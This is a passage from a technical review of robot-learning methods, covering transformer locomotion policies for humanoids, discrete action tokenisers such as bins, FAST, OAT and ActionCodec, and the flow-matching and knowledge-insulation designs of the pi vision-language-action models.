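The second study used no reward. Each "token" is a real-valued vector $t_i=(o_i,a_i)$ that combines the observation $o_i$ and action $a_i$ at step $i$. A linear layer maps this vector to the transformer's internal size. The model predicts the whole next vector, including the sensor readings, and training minimises the squared error.

When the robot walks, the program executes the predicted action, discards the predicted sensor readings and uses the real ones for the next step. Radosavovic and colleagues considered quantising each number into bins or using a codebook, but found that regression worked reasonably well and kept it because it was simpler. They did not report a comparison of regression with either alternative.

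Because the model predicts sensor readings as well as actions, it can also learn from recordings without actions. A learned vector $[\mathrm{M}]$ replaces each missing action, and the loss ignores the predictions for those actions. The model still has to predict how the body will move next. It uses the same parameters for recordings with and without actions, so what it learns about movement can help it choose actions.

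Only one of the four data sources included actions. It consisted of 10,000 ten-second runs by the controller from the first study, a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. Agility's controller supplied another 20,000 runs of the same length, but it outputs torques instead of target angles, so the researchers kept only the observations. The third source was about 1,000 motion-capture recordings of people standing, walking and running.

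The last data source was YouTube videos of people. Software estimated the person's 3D pose, and an optimisation program found joint angles that would make Digit follow the same movement. The researchers discarded videos that fit poorly. The result is a sequence of approximate joint readings, with no motor commands, for a movement the robot never made.

### The 27-hour result and the ablations

The robot used the resulting policy to walk around San Francisco for a week, on pavements, concrete, asphalt and dirt. Radosavovic and colleagues report that 27 hours of walking data were enough to train a model that worked on the real robot. This figure probably refers to the 10,000 runs with actions, which last about 27.8 hours in total.

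In simulation, the policy followed the commanded path more accurately than the reinforcement learning controller whose actions it had learned to predict. Its knee movements were also more regular. Because all the actions came from one controller, training with squared error did not have to average over many different ways of acting. It may have helped by smoothing out small irregularities in the recordings.

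The robot also walked backwards at up to 0.5 m/s, although none of the recordings with actions showed backward walking. The commands to Agility's controller did include it, so a model trained on all four sources had data on how the body moves when walking backwards.

The ablations compared the average distance between the robot's actual path and the ideal one, where lower is better:

| Design choice | Error | Alternative | Error |
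|---|---|---|---|
| Predict observations and actions | 0.305 | Predict actions only | 0.335 |
| Observation and action in one position | 0.310 | One position each | 0.299 |
| Predict each kind of input from the same kind | 0.299 | Predict each from the other kind | 0.338 |
| Train on all data together | 0.310 | Train on observations first, then actions | 0.311 |

Predicting observations as well as actions reduced the error by 9%, which supports modelling whole trajectories instead of only copying actions. Adding the recordings without actions improved the results further. Putting observations and actions in separate positions helped slightly but doubled the sequence length. More data, longer histories and larger models (up to 8 million parameters) also reduced the error.

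Across 14 models, the error in predicting held-out recordings correlated strongly with the error in following a path ($r=0.87$). Separate positions were an exception, giving worse predictions (0.98 against 0.88) but slightly better walking.

### Prediction first, then reward

A model trained only on recordings of gentle terrain learns little about walking on steep or rocky ground. In the follow-up, Radosavovic and colleagues first trained the transformer to predict flat-ground trajectories, then improved it with PPO on simulated hills, slopes and obstacles. They again left all inputs and outputs unquantised. PPO can easily continue from the first stage because a network trained with squared error already outputs the mean of the Gaussian from which PPO draws its actions. They made the Gaussian's initial spread unusually small so that random actions would not immediately undo what the network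 had learned in the first stage.

This second stage took about 100 million simulated steps. A model trained from scratch did worse even after 200 million. The finished controller completed five hikes near Berkeley, about 4.3 miles in total, and climbed San Francisco streets with gradients of up to 31%.

### Discrete codes in newer humanoid controllers

For whole-body movements such as dancing or crawling, a planner, a human operator or a recording often supplies the intended motion, and a tracking policy turns it into joint commands. These commands can remain continuous. The policy in *Holosoma-Tracker* (2026), for example, outputs 29 real-valued joint targets 50 times a second for the Unitree G1 humanoid. *OmniClone* (2026), a system for controlling a humanoid remotely, has the same division between teacher and student as the first Berkeley study, and uses transformers for both.

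Newer systems that use discrete codes often use them to describe the intended motion. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a tracking policy at Nvidia on more than 100 million frames of human motion. The policy compresses the next stretch of motion into 64 numbers and rounds each to one of 32 levels, a method called finite scalar quantisation. A decoder combines these numbers with the robot's sensor readings and outputs a Gaussian over 29 joint targets, so the motor command is still continuous. The encoders and decoders are feed-forward networks, so this design does not depend on a transformer.

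Luo and colleagues wanted a code that other models could produce easily. They tested it with a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Over three tasks, with 10 to 20 trials each, the robot succeeded in 68% of trials when this model predicted the codes and in 27% when it predicted human body poses. The codes are both learned and rounded, and the experiment did not test the same learned numbers without rounding, so it does not show how much rounding contributed to the difference. Coarser rounding reduced accuracy. In a smaller version with 32 numbers, going from 32 levels to 16 raised the average position error on unfamiliar motions from 30.3 to 35.7 mm.

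Drolet, Arenz and Peters (2026), in *Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Stochastic Motion Tokenization*, use a transformer to generate discrete codes. Each 0.8 seconds of motion becomes 16 codes from a vocabulary of 1,024, and the transformer predicts the next group of codes from a description of the behaviour and the recent motion. A separate tracking policy, trained with PPO, makes the robot follow the generated motion. They chose discrete codes partly because a person in mid-stride may go on to walk, turn or gesture, and a model trained with cross-entropy can assign probability to each option. On a real G1, the system produced dancing, fighting and walking sequences of 16.8 seconds each. They compared three discrete tokenisers but no continuous one.

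*Humanoid Loco-Manipulation With Discrete VLA Model* (2026) takes a similar approach for tasks that combine walking with handling objects. Its model generates symbols for the hands, body and other parts of the motion, and a decoder turns them into commands for a separate whole-body controller.

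## Robot actions as discrete tokens, from Gato to FAST

Unlike the humanoid controllers, which only had to move, a robot arm that follows written instructions also has to recognise a carrot and interpret "put it in the bowl". Robot demonstrations cover few of the objects and phrases it will meet, but vision-language models have already learned much of this ability from text and images on the internet. These models output discrete symbols, which is the main reason engineers began to quantise the actions of robot arms.

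### What a language model offers ready-made

A pretrained language model has an output layer that scores each vocabulary entry, a cross-entropy loss, and code that generates tokens one at a time. If engineers assign some vocabulary entries to bins of joint angle or hand position, all three work on robot data unchanged, and learning from demonstrations becomes next-token prediction. A continuous output needs an extra part, such as a regression head or a flow-matching network, whose parameters usually start from random values. In *FAST* (2025), Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues list compatibility with any pretrained autoregressive transformer, without modification, among the advantages of their discrete scheme. A softmax over bins can also represent several good actions at once, such as passing an obstacle on either side.

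### Bins in Gato, RT-1, RT-2 and OpenVLA

In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed, Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind trained a single transformer with 1.2 billion parameters on 604 tasks. Their system, Gato, plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. Its training data included text, though it did not start from a pretrained language model. The team converted everything except images into integers so that they could train and sample the network like a language model.

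Gato represents text as integers from 0 to 31,999. It sorts continuous values, including sensor readings and actions, into 1,024 bins of equal width between −1 and 1, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023. Gato generates an action one token at a time, and the program then converts the tokens back into real numbers.

Values that can lie outside this range first go through µ-law encoding, a logarithmic compression. *A System for Morphology-Task Generalization via Unified Representation and Behavior Distillation* (2022), which tested Gato's scheme on simulated bodies, gives the formula as

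$$F(x)=\operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\ln(100\,|x|+1)}{\ln(100\times256+1)}.$$

Gato's mu-law encoding maps the range from −256 to 256 onto −1 to 1, with finer resolution for small values. Values between −1 and 1 make up 0.4% of the original range but receive about 45% of the bins. Trajectory Transformer's quantile bins serve a similar purpose, but their widths depend on the data instead of a fixed formula.

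*RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a much smaller model, with 35 million parameters, built at Google for a wheeled robot with one arm. At each step the model outputs 11 variables: seven for the arm and gripper, three for the base, and one that switches between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping. Each variable's range is divided into 256 equal bins. The transformer outputs only action tokens, so they do not share a vocabulary with text. Camera images enter it as real-valued vectors. Brohan and colleagues collected about 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots over 17 months. The trained model carried out more than 700 instructions from its training set with a 97% success rate, choosing three actions a second.

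RT-1 was trained with the same loss as a language model, but it did not draw on a language model's knowledge. For *RT-2* (2023), many of the same researchers trained vision-language models to output robot actions. They again divided each action variable into 256 bins, and they represented the bins with tokens from the models' existing vocabulary. OpenVLA, an openly released model with seven billion parameters, followed in 2024.

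*VQ-VLA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenVLA's scheme. The 256 bins span the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, so that a few extreme readings don't make all the bins too wide. If nearly all sideways movements lie between −5 and 5 cm, including a single faulty reading of 100 cm would make every bin about ten times wider. OpenVLA's underlying language model, Llama, had only 100 spare vocabulary entries, so the developers overwrote the 256 least-used tokens.

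Pertsch and colleagues summarise results from RT-2, OpenVLA and related models as showing that starting from internet-trained weights improves a policy's ability to follow varied commands and to cope with new objects and backgrounds. A robot can pick up an object that never appeared in its demonstrations if the vision-language model can already recognise it. These results support using pretrained weights more than they support dividing actions into bins, because an engineer can also attach a continuous output to the same weights.

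Early evidence on whether bins helped was mixed. RT-1 did worse when Brohan and colleagues replaced its bins with continuous outputs. But *A System for Morphology-Task Generalization* reports that, for its simulated bodies, predicting continuous values worked better than using 1,024 Gato-style bins, possibly because binning introduced rounding errors.

### Why bins fail at high control rates

RT-1 chose three actions a second. Folding a shirt with two arms takes faster control, and Pertsch and colleagues used 50 actions a second for it. With 14 joint and gripper values and one symbol for each, a one-second action chunk requires

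$$14\times50=700$$

symbols, which the model has to generate one after another.

The length slows the robot down, but the effect on training is worse. Suppose a joint takes 20 seconds to cross its whole range of 256 bins. At five readings a second, it moves about 2.6 bins between readings, so the model has to learn something about the motion to predict the next symbol. At 50 readings a second, it moves about a quarter of a bin, so its symbol stays the same about three times out of four. The model can then get a low loss by repeating the joint's previous symbol, because in training it sees the correct earlier symbols. When the robot acts, the model has to continue from its own output, and if it has mainly learned to copy, the arm hardly moves.

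Pertsch and colleagues argue that a model learns from a token only to the extent that it adds information to the earlier tokens. For a smooth movement, this added information approaches zero as the time between samples shrinks.

FAST demonstrated the problem with an artificial task in which a small transformer had to draw a smooth curve through four given points. The curves stayed the same, but the number of samples per curve rose from 25 to 800. With 256 bins, the predictions were good at low sampling rates but got steadily worse as the rate rose, until the model just repeated the first value.

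Real systems show the same behaviour. OpenVLA normally predicts one action at a time. When Wang and colleagues had it generate chunks of five with the usual bins, its success rate on 90 simulated tasks fell from 74.8% to 66.5%. On a real arm running at 20 actions a second, success at putting a toy into a basket fell from 20% to zero. The five actions in a chunk were almost identical.

*ActionCodec* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks with written instructions. A model with bins succeeded in 53.4% of trials when it predicted eight steps at a time (56 symbols) and in 3.5% when it predicted 20 steps (140 symbols).

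Keeping chunks short avoids some of this. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) still uses 256 bins for a two-armed robot, but predicts only five steps of 14 numbers each, or 70 symbols.

### How FAST compresses a movement

In January 2025, Pertsch and colleagues at Berkeley, Stanford and the company Physical Intelligence released FAST, which compresses each chunk of actions before the transformer learns to predict it. The method resembles JPEG image compression. A smooth movement consists mostly of slow changes, so a few numbers can describe its shape.

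The first step is normalisation. For each coordinate, the program maps the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data to −1 and 1. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the $H$ readings $a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}$ of one coordinate as a sum of cosine waves of increasing frequency. In its standard form, the coefficient of wave $k$ is

$$C_k=s_k\sum_{n=0}^{H-1}a_n\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi(2n+1)k}{2H}\right),$$

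with $s_0=\sqrt{1/H}$ and $s_k=\sqrt{2/H}$ for the others. $C_0$ reflects the average position, $C_1$ the overall drift from start to end, and later coefficients faster changes. This step loses nothing, because the readings can be recovered exactly from the coefficients.

Take a chunk of four readings from two joints. The first joint moves steadily through 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the second stays at 0.2. Their coefficients are

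$$(0.80,\,-0.45,\,0,\,-0.03)\quad\text{and}\quad(0.40,\,0,\,0,\,0).$$

The next step, quantisation, multiplies every coefficient by 10 and rounds it to a whole number, which gives $(8,-4,0,0)$ and $(4,0,0,0)$. It is the only step that discards detail. A larger multiplier would preserve more precision but leave fewer zeros.

The program then joins the numbers into one list, starting with the lowest frequency of every joint:

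$$8,\;4,\;-4,\;0,\;0,\;0,\;0,\;0.$$

With this order, the transformer predicts the general shape of the whole movement before the details. Pertsch and colleagues found that the robot behaved more stably this way than when the sequence listed all the frequencies of one joint before those of the next.

Finally, byte-pair encoding shortens the list. This method, which language models also use to build their vocabularies, repeatedly replaces the most common pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol. If runs of zeros are frequent in the training data, the five zeros can become a single symbol. The chunk then takes four symbols instead of the eight that bins would need.

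To decode the result, the program expands the symbols, divides the numbers by 10 and reverses the cosine transform. The recovered values for the first joint are about 0.14, 0.29, 0.51 and 0.66, with a maximum error of 0.04. Those for the second joint match the originals exactly.

The advantage grows with the control rate. If the first joint makes the same movement but the robot samples it at eight time steps instead of four, the rounded coefficients are $(11,-6,0,-1,0,0,0,0)$. Binning would need twice as many symbols, while the number of non-zero coefficients rises only from two to three.

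Pertsch and colleagues used a multiplier of 10 and a vocabulary of 1,024 symbols for every dataset. These symbols replaced the least-used entries in the vision-language model's vocabulary. Plain bins were still good enough for the joint readings the model receives as input, because it does not have to predict them.

### FAST against bins and π0

At similar accuracy, one second of movement takes the following number of symbols:

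| Dataset | Numbers per action | Actions per second | Bins | FAST (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2, one arm | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID, one arm | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table, one arm | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding a shirt, two arms | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

FAST needs roughly 30 symbols per arm whatever the control rate, which suggests that the count depends mainly on how complex the movement is.

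Policies trained with FAST learned to clear the table and fold shirts, while policies trained with bins made no progress on either task. FAST also substantially improved OpenVLA's shirt folding, so the benefit did not depend on one base model. Without byte-pair encoding, FAST performed worse but still better than bins. This suggests much of the benefit comes from the cosine transform, which packs most of the information into a few symbols.

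Pertsch and colleagues also trained a policy on DROID, a large collection of demonstrations from many places, and tested it in new rooms, with new objects and camera angles. It handled simple tasks on three university campuses without further training, which no earlier policy trained on DROID had been shown to do.

FAST+, a general-purpose version of FAST, uses byte-pair encoding trained on about a million one-second action chunks from many robots. It at least halved the number of symbols for robots it had not seen, including humanoids and dexterous hands, and policies using it had about the same success rates as those using versions fitted to one dataset. But on the humanoids and hands, FAST+ was tested only for compression, not for control.

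A stronger comparison is with π0, a model from Physical Intelligence that produces continuous action chunks by flow matching. Pertsch and colleagues trained the same base model to predict FAST symbols instead. On small datasets (less than 50 hours of demonstrations), the two versions did about equally well. On the larger table-clearing dataset, the FAST version reached high performance in a third of the training steps the flow-matching version needed. On DROID, it followed instructions more closely than the flow-matching version, which often ignored them.

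When trained on π0's full mixture of about 10,000 hours of robot data, the FAST version matched π0 overall, including at folding laundry from a basket, and took a fifth of the GPU time to train. With equal training computation, the FAST version was clearly better.

On LIBERO, Dong and colleagues list an average success rate of 94.2% for π0 and 85.5% for its FAST version. Most of the gap comes from the suite of long tasks, where π0 scores 85.2% and the FAST version scores 60.2%.

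FAST is also much slower when the robot acts. On the same graphics card, π0 computes a one-second chunk in about 100 milliseconds, while the FAST version takes about 750. The FAST version has to generate 30 to 60 symbols in sequence, each with the full two-billion-parameter language model, whereas π0 takes ten flow-matching steps with a separate network of 300 million parameters. With FAST, a robot that finishes each chunk before computing the next would stand still about 43% of the time. This did no harm in tasks where only the robot moved things, but it would be a problem for catching a ball. Later systems keep the training benefit and avoid the delay by using discrete actions as a training signal and a continuous network to move the robot.

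### Learned tokenisers

The cosine transform is a fixed formula. Other researchers instead train an encoder, a codebook and a decoder to compress motion, much as Jiang and colleagues did for their planner, and then train the policy to predict the codebook indices.

Wang and colleagues used this approach in VQ-VLA to replace OpenVLA's bins. Their tokeniser is trained to minimise reconstruction error and uses residual quantisation, in which each codebook after the first encodes the error left by the previous ones. For instance, if the first codebook can only represent multiples of 0.5, it stores 0.68 as 0.5, and a second codebook with steps of 0.1 stores the remaining 0.18 as 0.2. The sum is 0.7, which is much closer to 0.68 than 0.5 is.

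They argue that a good tokeniser must be precise and trained on a large, varied set of movements, and that simulated movements are nearly as useful as real ones. A tokeniser trained on 30,000 simulated sequences gave a success rate of only 14.4% on LIBERO's 90 short tasks. Adding 10,000 sequences from another simulator raised it to 81.0%, compared with 73.5% for OpenVLA's bins. The improvement supports their argument about data, but the first result also shows how badly a learned tokeniser can fail when its training data do not suit the task.

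On four short real-world tasks, their best tokeniser raised the average success rate from 23% to 46%. Because the model predicts five actions at once, the robot ran at 11.8 actions a second instead of 4.2. The baseline was OpenVLA with its usual single-step output, so some of the improvement in success rate may come from predicting several actions at once rather than from the tokeniser.

Liu, Han and colleagues argue in *OAT* (2026) that accurate reconstruction is not enough for a tokeniser to support good policies. In their experiments, both bins and FAST reproduced movements well but led to poor policies. They propose that a tokeniser should produce few symbols, ordered from coarse to fine, and that every sequence of symbols should decode to a valid movement.

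FAST does not meet the second requirement. In the two-joint example, the decoder needs exactly eight coefficients. If the transformer generates 8, 4, −4 and then a symbol that stands for three zeros, the decoder has only six, so the sequence does not describe any movement.

OAT turns 32 steps of motion into eight tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. During training, Liu and colleagues hide a random number of tokens at the end of the sequence, so the decoder often has to reconstruct the motion from only the first few. This is meant to put the most important information first, so a robot can stop generating early and still get a rough but usable action. On LIBERO, the success rate rose from 11.7% with one token to 46.4% with four and 56.3% with all eight. A version trained without hiding tokens reached 35.2%.

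In the same tests, bins scored 14.4%, FAST 23.0% and a continuous diffusion policy 36.6%. OAT was also the fastest of the four, at 27 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 42 for diffusion, 114 for FAST and 517 for bins. Generating discrete tokens can therefore be faster than generating continuous actions, provided there are few tokens. In two real-world tasks with 20 trials each, OAT succeeded 16 times in both, and diffusion 14 times in one and 11 in the other.

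Increasing the vocabulary from 240 to 1,000 symbols raised the success rate from 29.2% to 56.3%, but a further increase to 4,375 symbols lowered the rate to 46.9%. Liu and colleagues explain that finer symbols describe a movement more accurately but are harder to predict.

Dong and colleagues designed ActionCodec to produce symbols that a vision-language model can learn from easily. They put most weight on stability, meaning that two chunks starting one step apart should get mostly the same symbols, because they describe nearly the same movement. This overlap is 72% for ActionCodec and 19% for FAST. Among three test versions with different overlaps, the one with 70% reached a success rate of 33.4% after 500 training steps, compared with 2% for FAST.

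Liu and colleagues also recommend using few symbols and a modest vocabulary (they chose 16 symbols from 2,048), training the tokeniser so that its codes relate to the written instruction, and making the symbols depend less on one another. With the same 2.2-billion-parameter base model, ActionCodec averaged 95.5% on LIBERO, compared with 90.6% for FAST and 53.4% for bins. Extra codebooks improved the reconstruction but added only 0.3 points, which supports their view that accurate reconstruction alone does not make a good tokeniser.

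The two groups disagree about whether each symbol should depend on the earlier ones. OAT's encoder lets each symbol build on those before it. Dong and colleagues tried a similar design and found that a single wrong symbol damaged the rest of the movement more than it did with their own encoder, which produces the symbols separately. Neither group tested the other's tokeniser.

### Conflicting rankings

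Published scores for the same tokeniser vary enormously. *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026) introduces another one, CATok, and compares it with bins, FAST and OAT. The average success rates on LIBERO, in percent, from three groups are:

| Tokeniser | Liu and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | CATok's developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins | 14.4 | 53.4 | 68.7 |
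| FAST | 23.0 | 90.6 | 95.5 |
| OAT | 56.3 | – | 57.1 |
| ActionCodec | – | 95.5 | – |
| CATok | – | – | 95.9 |

OAT scores about the same in both papers that include it, but FAST scores less than half as much as OAT in one and far more than OAT in the other. The choice of base model probably explains much of this difference. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision-language model, and the CATok tests on LIBERO started from a model already trained on robot data with FAST symbols, which gives FAST an advantage. A large pretrained model may also produce fewer of the invalid sequences that Liu and colleagues blame for FAST's poor results, although these scores can't confirm that.

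The CATok paper also reports two comparisons that start from a vision-language model without robot training, which are fairer to the other tokenisers. On 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, CATok succeeded in 48.9% of trials, FAST in 47.8%, OAT in 22.9% and bins in 21.3%. On four tasks for a single arm, trained on BridgeV2 data, which has five actions a second, bins scored 44.8% and FAST 46.9%. Bins came close to FAST on the slow single arm but did much worse with two arms and longer chunks, as Pertsch and colleagues' explanation predicts.

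In CATok, the transformer predicts 16 discrete tokens, and a flow-matching decoder uses them to turn noise into a continuous movement. The decoder uses all 16 at the start, when it settles the movement's overall shape, then drops them one by one from the front, so only the last few influence the final details. Removing this schedule lowered the average success rate on LIBERO from 95.9% to 91.4%.

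CATok's lead over FAST was small in simulation. On the four single-arm tasks, CATok scored 49.0% and FAST 46.9%, a difference of two trials out of 96. The gap was larger on a real arm, where CATok succeeded 20 percentage points more often in each of three groups of tasks.

### Actions as ordinary digits

VLA-0, which Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues published in 2025, represents robot actions as ordinary text instead of special symbols. It divides each coordinate's range into 1,000 levels, and the vision-language model outputs the level as a number. On a scale from −1 to 1, for example, 0.14 becomes "570". The values are still quantised, but the model's vocabulary and network are unchanged.

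In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, VLA-0 averages 94.7% on LIBERO without earlier training on robot data. Under the same condition, π0.5, the successor to π0, reaches 93.3%, and the FAST version of π0 reaches 71.8%. So a model can learn precise control from plain numbers, at least on these simulated tasks.

The result seems to depend heavily on how the model is trained. In their own set-up, Dong and colleagues got the 53.4% in the table with 1,000 bins per coordinate and a new vocabulary entry for each bin, and 49.6% with the raw decimal values written as text. VLA-0's score comes from its developers' own training procedure, so the difference between its score and these does not show that digits are better than special symbols.

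Generating actions as text is also slow. Eight steps of seven numbers, written as raw decimals, required about 312 symbols and took 12.7 seconds to generate, whereas ActionCodec produced 20 steps in 0.9 seconds.

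## The π models: continuous actions from a network also trained on tokens

Models that use FAST learn quickly but generate actions slowly, while π0, which uses flow matching, learns more slowly but generates actions faster. Physical Intelligence, which released π0 in October 2024, has since combined the two approaches in newer models that learn partly from discrete action tokens but control the robot with a network that outputs continuous actions.

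### Two predecessors: ACT and Diffusion Policy

π0 builds on two methods from 2023. Zhao and colleagues introduced ACT, short for Action Chunking with Transformers, for a low-cost two-armed robot. Its transformer outputs a whole chunk of real-valued joint targets in one pass, and training minimises the absolute error. Chi and colleagues introduced Diffusion Policy, which generates a chunk by diffusion and can therefore reproduce several ways of doing the same task.

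Both methods were designed to learn one dexterous task at a time from a modest number of demonstrations. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) kept the action chunks and the generation from noise, but added a pretrained vision-language model and trained the combined model on data from many kinds of robot.

### Flow matching, worked by hand

Flow matching trains a network to say in which direction, and how fast, a noisy action should move to become a plausible one. Let $A$ be a demonstrated action chunk and $\varepsilon$ random noise of the same shape, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. For a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the training program mixes them:

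$$A^\tau=\tau A+(1-\tau)\varepsilon .$$

At $\tau=0$ the mixture is pure noise and at $\tau=1$ it is the demonstrated action. As $\tau$ grows, the mixture moves in a straight line with velocity $A-\varepsilon$. The network $v_\theta$ sees the mixture, $\tau$ and the observation $o$, and learns to predict this velocity with a squared error:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau,\tau,o)-(A-\varepsilon)\rVert^2 .$$

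To generate an action, the program draws fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps of size $\delta$, a procedure called Euler integration:

$$A^{\tau+\delta}=A^\tau+\delta\,v_\theta(A^\tau,\tau,o).$$

(Black and colleagues print the velocity with the opposite sign, $\varepsilon-A$. With their own update rule, that would carry the noise away from the action.)

The left-or-right example shows what happens to a single coordinate. Half of the demonstrators chose $-1$ and half chose $+1$. A given noisy value $x$ could have come from either, so the best prediction is the average velocity over both possibilities. For this example it has an exact formula:

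$$v(x,\tau)=\frac{m-x}{1-\tau},\qquad m=\tanh\!\left(\frac{\tau x}{(1-\tau)^2}\right),$$

where $m$ is the average demonstrated action among those that could have produced $x$. Suppose the noise is 0.4 and the program takes five steps of 0.2:

| τ | Current value x | Average action m | Velocity | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.000 | −0.400 | 0.320 |
| 0.2 | 0.320 | 0.100 | −0.275 | 0.265 |
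| 0.4 | 0.265 | 0.286 | 0.035 | 0.272 |
| 0.6 | 0.272 | 0.770 | 1.245 | 0.521 |
| 0.8 | 0.521 | 1.000 | 2.395 | 1.000 |

At first the noisy value gives little information about the side, so $m$ is near zero and the value drifts towards the middle. But it stays slightly positive, and as $\tau$ grows, a slightly positive value becomes strong evidence for $+1$, so the robot passes on the right. Starting from −0.4, the same calculation ends at −1.

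The five steps can end in front of the obstacle if they start very close to zero. From 0.01, for example, they end at about 0.3. About 4% of random starts end between −0.9 and 0.9. With ten steps almost none do, because the program can correct its course more often. This is a small example of the difficulty that Datres and colleagues describe for smooth maps from noise to actions.

### π0's action expert

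π0 starts from PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with three billion parameters. Black and colleagues added a second, smaller set of transformer weights with 300 million parameters, which they call the *action expert*. Images and words pass through the large set, known as the backbone, while the robot's joint readings and the noisy actions pass through the small one. The two sets meet only in the attention layers, where the expert's queries can match keys from the backbone. The expert can therefore use the backbone's internal description of the scene and the instruction at every layer.

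An action chunk has 50 steps, each occupying one position in the sequence. Each position holds a complete action as a real-valued vector of up to 18 numbers, enough for two arms, two grippers, a mobile base and a movable torso. All 50 positions can attend to one another, so the expert refines the whole movement together instead of generating it one step at a time.

Images and words cannot attend to the joint readings or the actions, which keeps the backbone's input close to its original training data. This also saves time, because the backbone's keys and values stay the same while the actions change, so the program computes them once and reuses them in all ten integration steps. On a consumer graphics card, encoding the images takes 14 milliseconds, the backbone's single pass takes 32, and ten passes through the expert take 27, for a total of 73. The robot carries out 50 actions a second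 and computes a new chunk after every 25, or every half second.

Without further training for particular tasks, π0 folded shirts and cleared simple tables almost perfectly. It clearly outperformed OpenVLA, which divides actions into bins, and Octo, a much smaller model that generates actions by diffusion. A version of π0 trained for no more steps than either of them also outperformed both.

Black and colleagues then trained π0 on new tasks and compared it with ACT and Diffusion Policy, which learned each task from scratch. π0 generally did better over ten trials per task. On putting a plastic container in a microwave, its advantage was large with one hour of demonstrations but disappeared with five. Pretraining therefore probably accounts for much of the difference, and the experiment provides little evidence about flow matching itself.

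### Knowledge insulation

π0 sometimes picked up a piece of rubbish when asked to put a spoon in a bin. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, May 2025) traced such failures to the way π0 learns. The action expert starts with random weights. During training, its errors produce gradients, which determine how each weight changes, and these flow through the attention layers into the backbone. Early gradients reflect the expert's random weights and can damage what the backbone learned from the internet.

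Freezing the backbone would protect it, but its original training did not include robot control, and its internal vectors lack information the expert needs. Driess and colleagues report 0% performance with a frozen backbone.

Their solution, *knowledge insulation*, gives the backbone its own lesson in robot control. For each demonstrated chunk, FAST produces a short sequence of discrete tokens, and the backbone learns to predict them with the same cross-entropy loss it uses for text. At the same time, the expert learns to generate the original continuous chunk by flow matching. The total loss is

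$$L=-\sum_j \log p_\theta(y_{j+1}\mid y_{1:j},o)\;+\;\alpha\,\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau,\tau,o)-(A-\varepsilon)\rVert^2,$$

where the tokens $y$ include both text and FAST symbols, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the flow-matching term.

The expert still reads the backbone, but its gradients stop there. In an attention layer, the expert's output becomes

$$E_a=P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b)+P_{aa}V_a .$$

$V_b$ and $V_a$ are the values from the backbone and the expert, and $P_{ab}$ and $P_{aa}$ are the attention weights that the expert gives to each. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ returns its input unchanged in the forward pass but lets no gradient flow back through it. It is also applied to the backbone's keys. The two parts of the loss now train separate weights and no longer conflict, so Driess and colleagues set $\alpha=1$.

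The FAST tokens and the continuous actions cannot attend to each other. Otherwise the expert could learn to read the actions from the tokens, which the model does not generate when the robot runs. At run time, the backbone processes the images and the instruction once, and the expert then produces the chunk in a few integration steps.

π0.5, released a month earlier, had used the same ingredients one after the other. Its developers first trained the backbone on FAST tokens alone, then added a new action expert and trained both together. Knowledge insulation merges the two stages into one. Both recipes also mix in ordinary vision-language data such as captions and questions about images.

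### What the ablations found

The clearest gain was in training speed. When models trained on many kinds of robot were tested on clearing a table, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance. The insulated model learned as quickly as the pure FAST version. Computing both losses increases the computation needed for training by about 20%, so the saving is still roughly sixfold.

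On the robot, the insulated model and the FAST version both cleared the table well, but the FAST version took twice as long because it generated actions slowly. In a task that required opening a kitchen drawer in an unfamiliar room, the FAST version followed instructions well but moved slowly and often failed to open the drawer.

The drawer task also showed that blocking gradients helped. Driess and colleagues trained a version with both losses but let the expert's gradients through, and it had trouble following language, as π0 did. The insulated model had the highest success and followed instructions best.

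The version without gradient blocking also followed instructions well on several tasks when its training mixture included enough ordinary vision-language data. This data mattered most when the robot had to pick up objects that appeared in none of its demonstrations. An approach that generated continuous actions with the backbone's own weights, adding very few randomly initialised ones, also followed language better than π0. This supports the explanation that randomly initialised weights damage language following.

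The quality of the tokens also affected the policy, even though the robot never executes them. Replacing FAST with plain bins gave a worse policy, though still a better one than training on continuous actions alone. Keeping only every fifth step of the binned sequence worked better than keeping every step, which fits the earlier finding that neighbouring bins in a fast, smooth movement carry little new information.

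The gains were smaller outside the company's own tasks. On DROID's tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and the FAST version scored 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. On the four standard LIBERO suites, the insulated model averaged 94.3% and π0 averaged 94.2%. LIBERO's test instructions and scenes closely match its training data, so a model can do well there without using much of what it learned from the internet.

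### π0.7

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) kept knowledge insulation and enlarged the model. The backbone, from Google's Gemma 3 family, has four billion parameters, and the action expert has 860 million. The expert still generates chunks of 50 action steps, but with five integration steps instead of ten. The robot executes 15 or 25 action steps before it switches to a new chunk.

The model computes the next chunk of actions while the arm is still moving, so the first few actions in the chunk are out of date by the time it is ready. The developers simulated delays of up to 12 steps in training, or 240 milliseconds at 50 actions a second, so that the model learns to continue smoothly from actions already under way.

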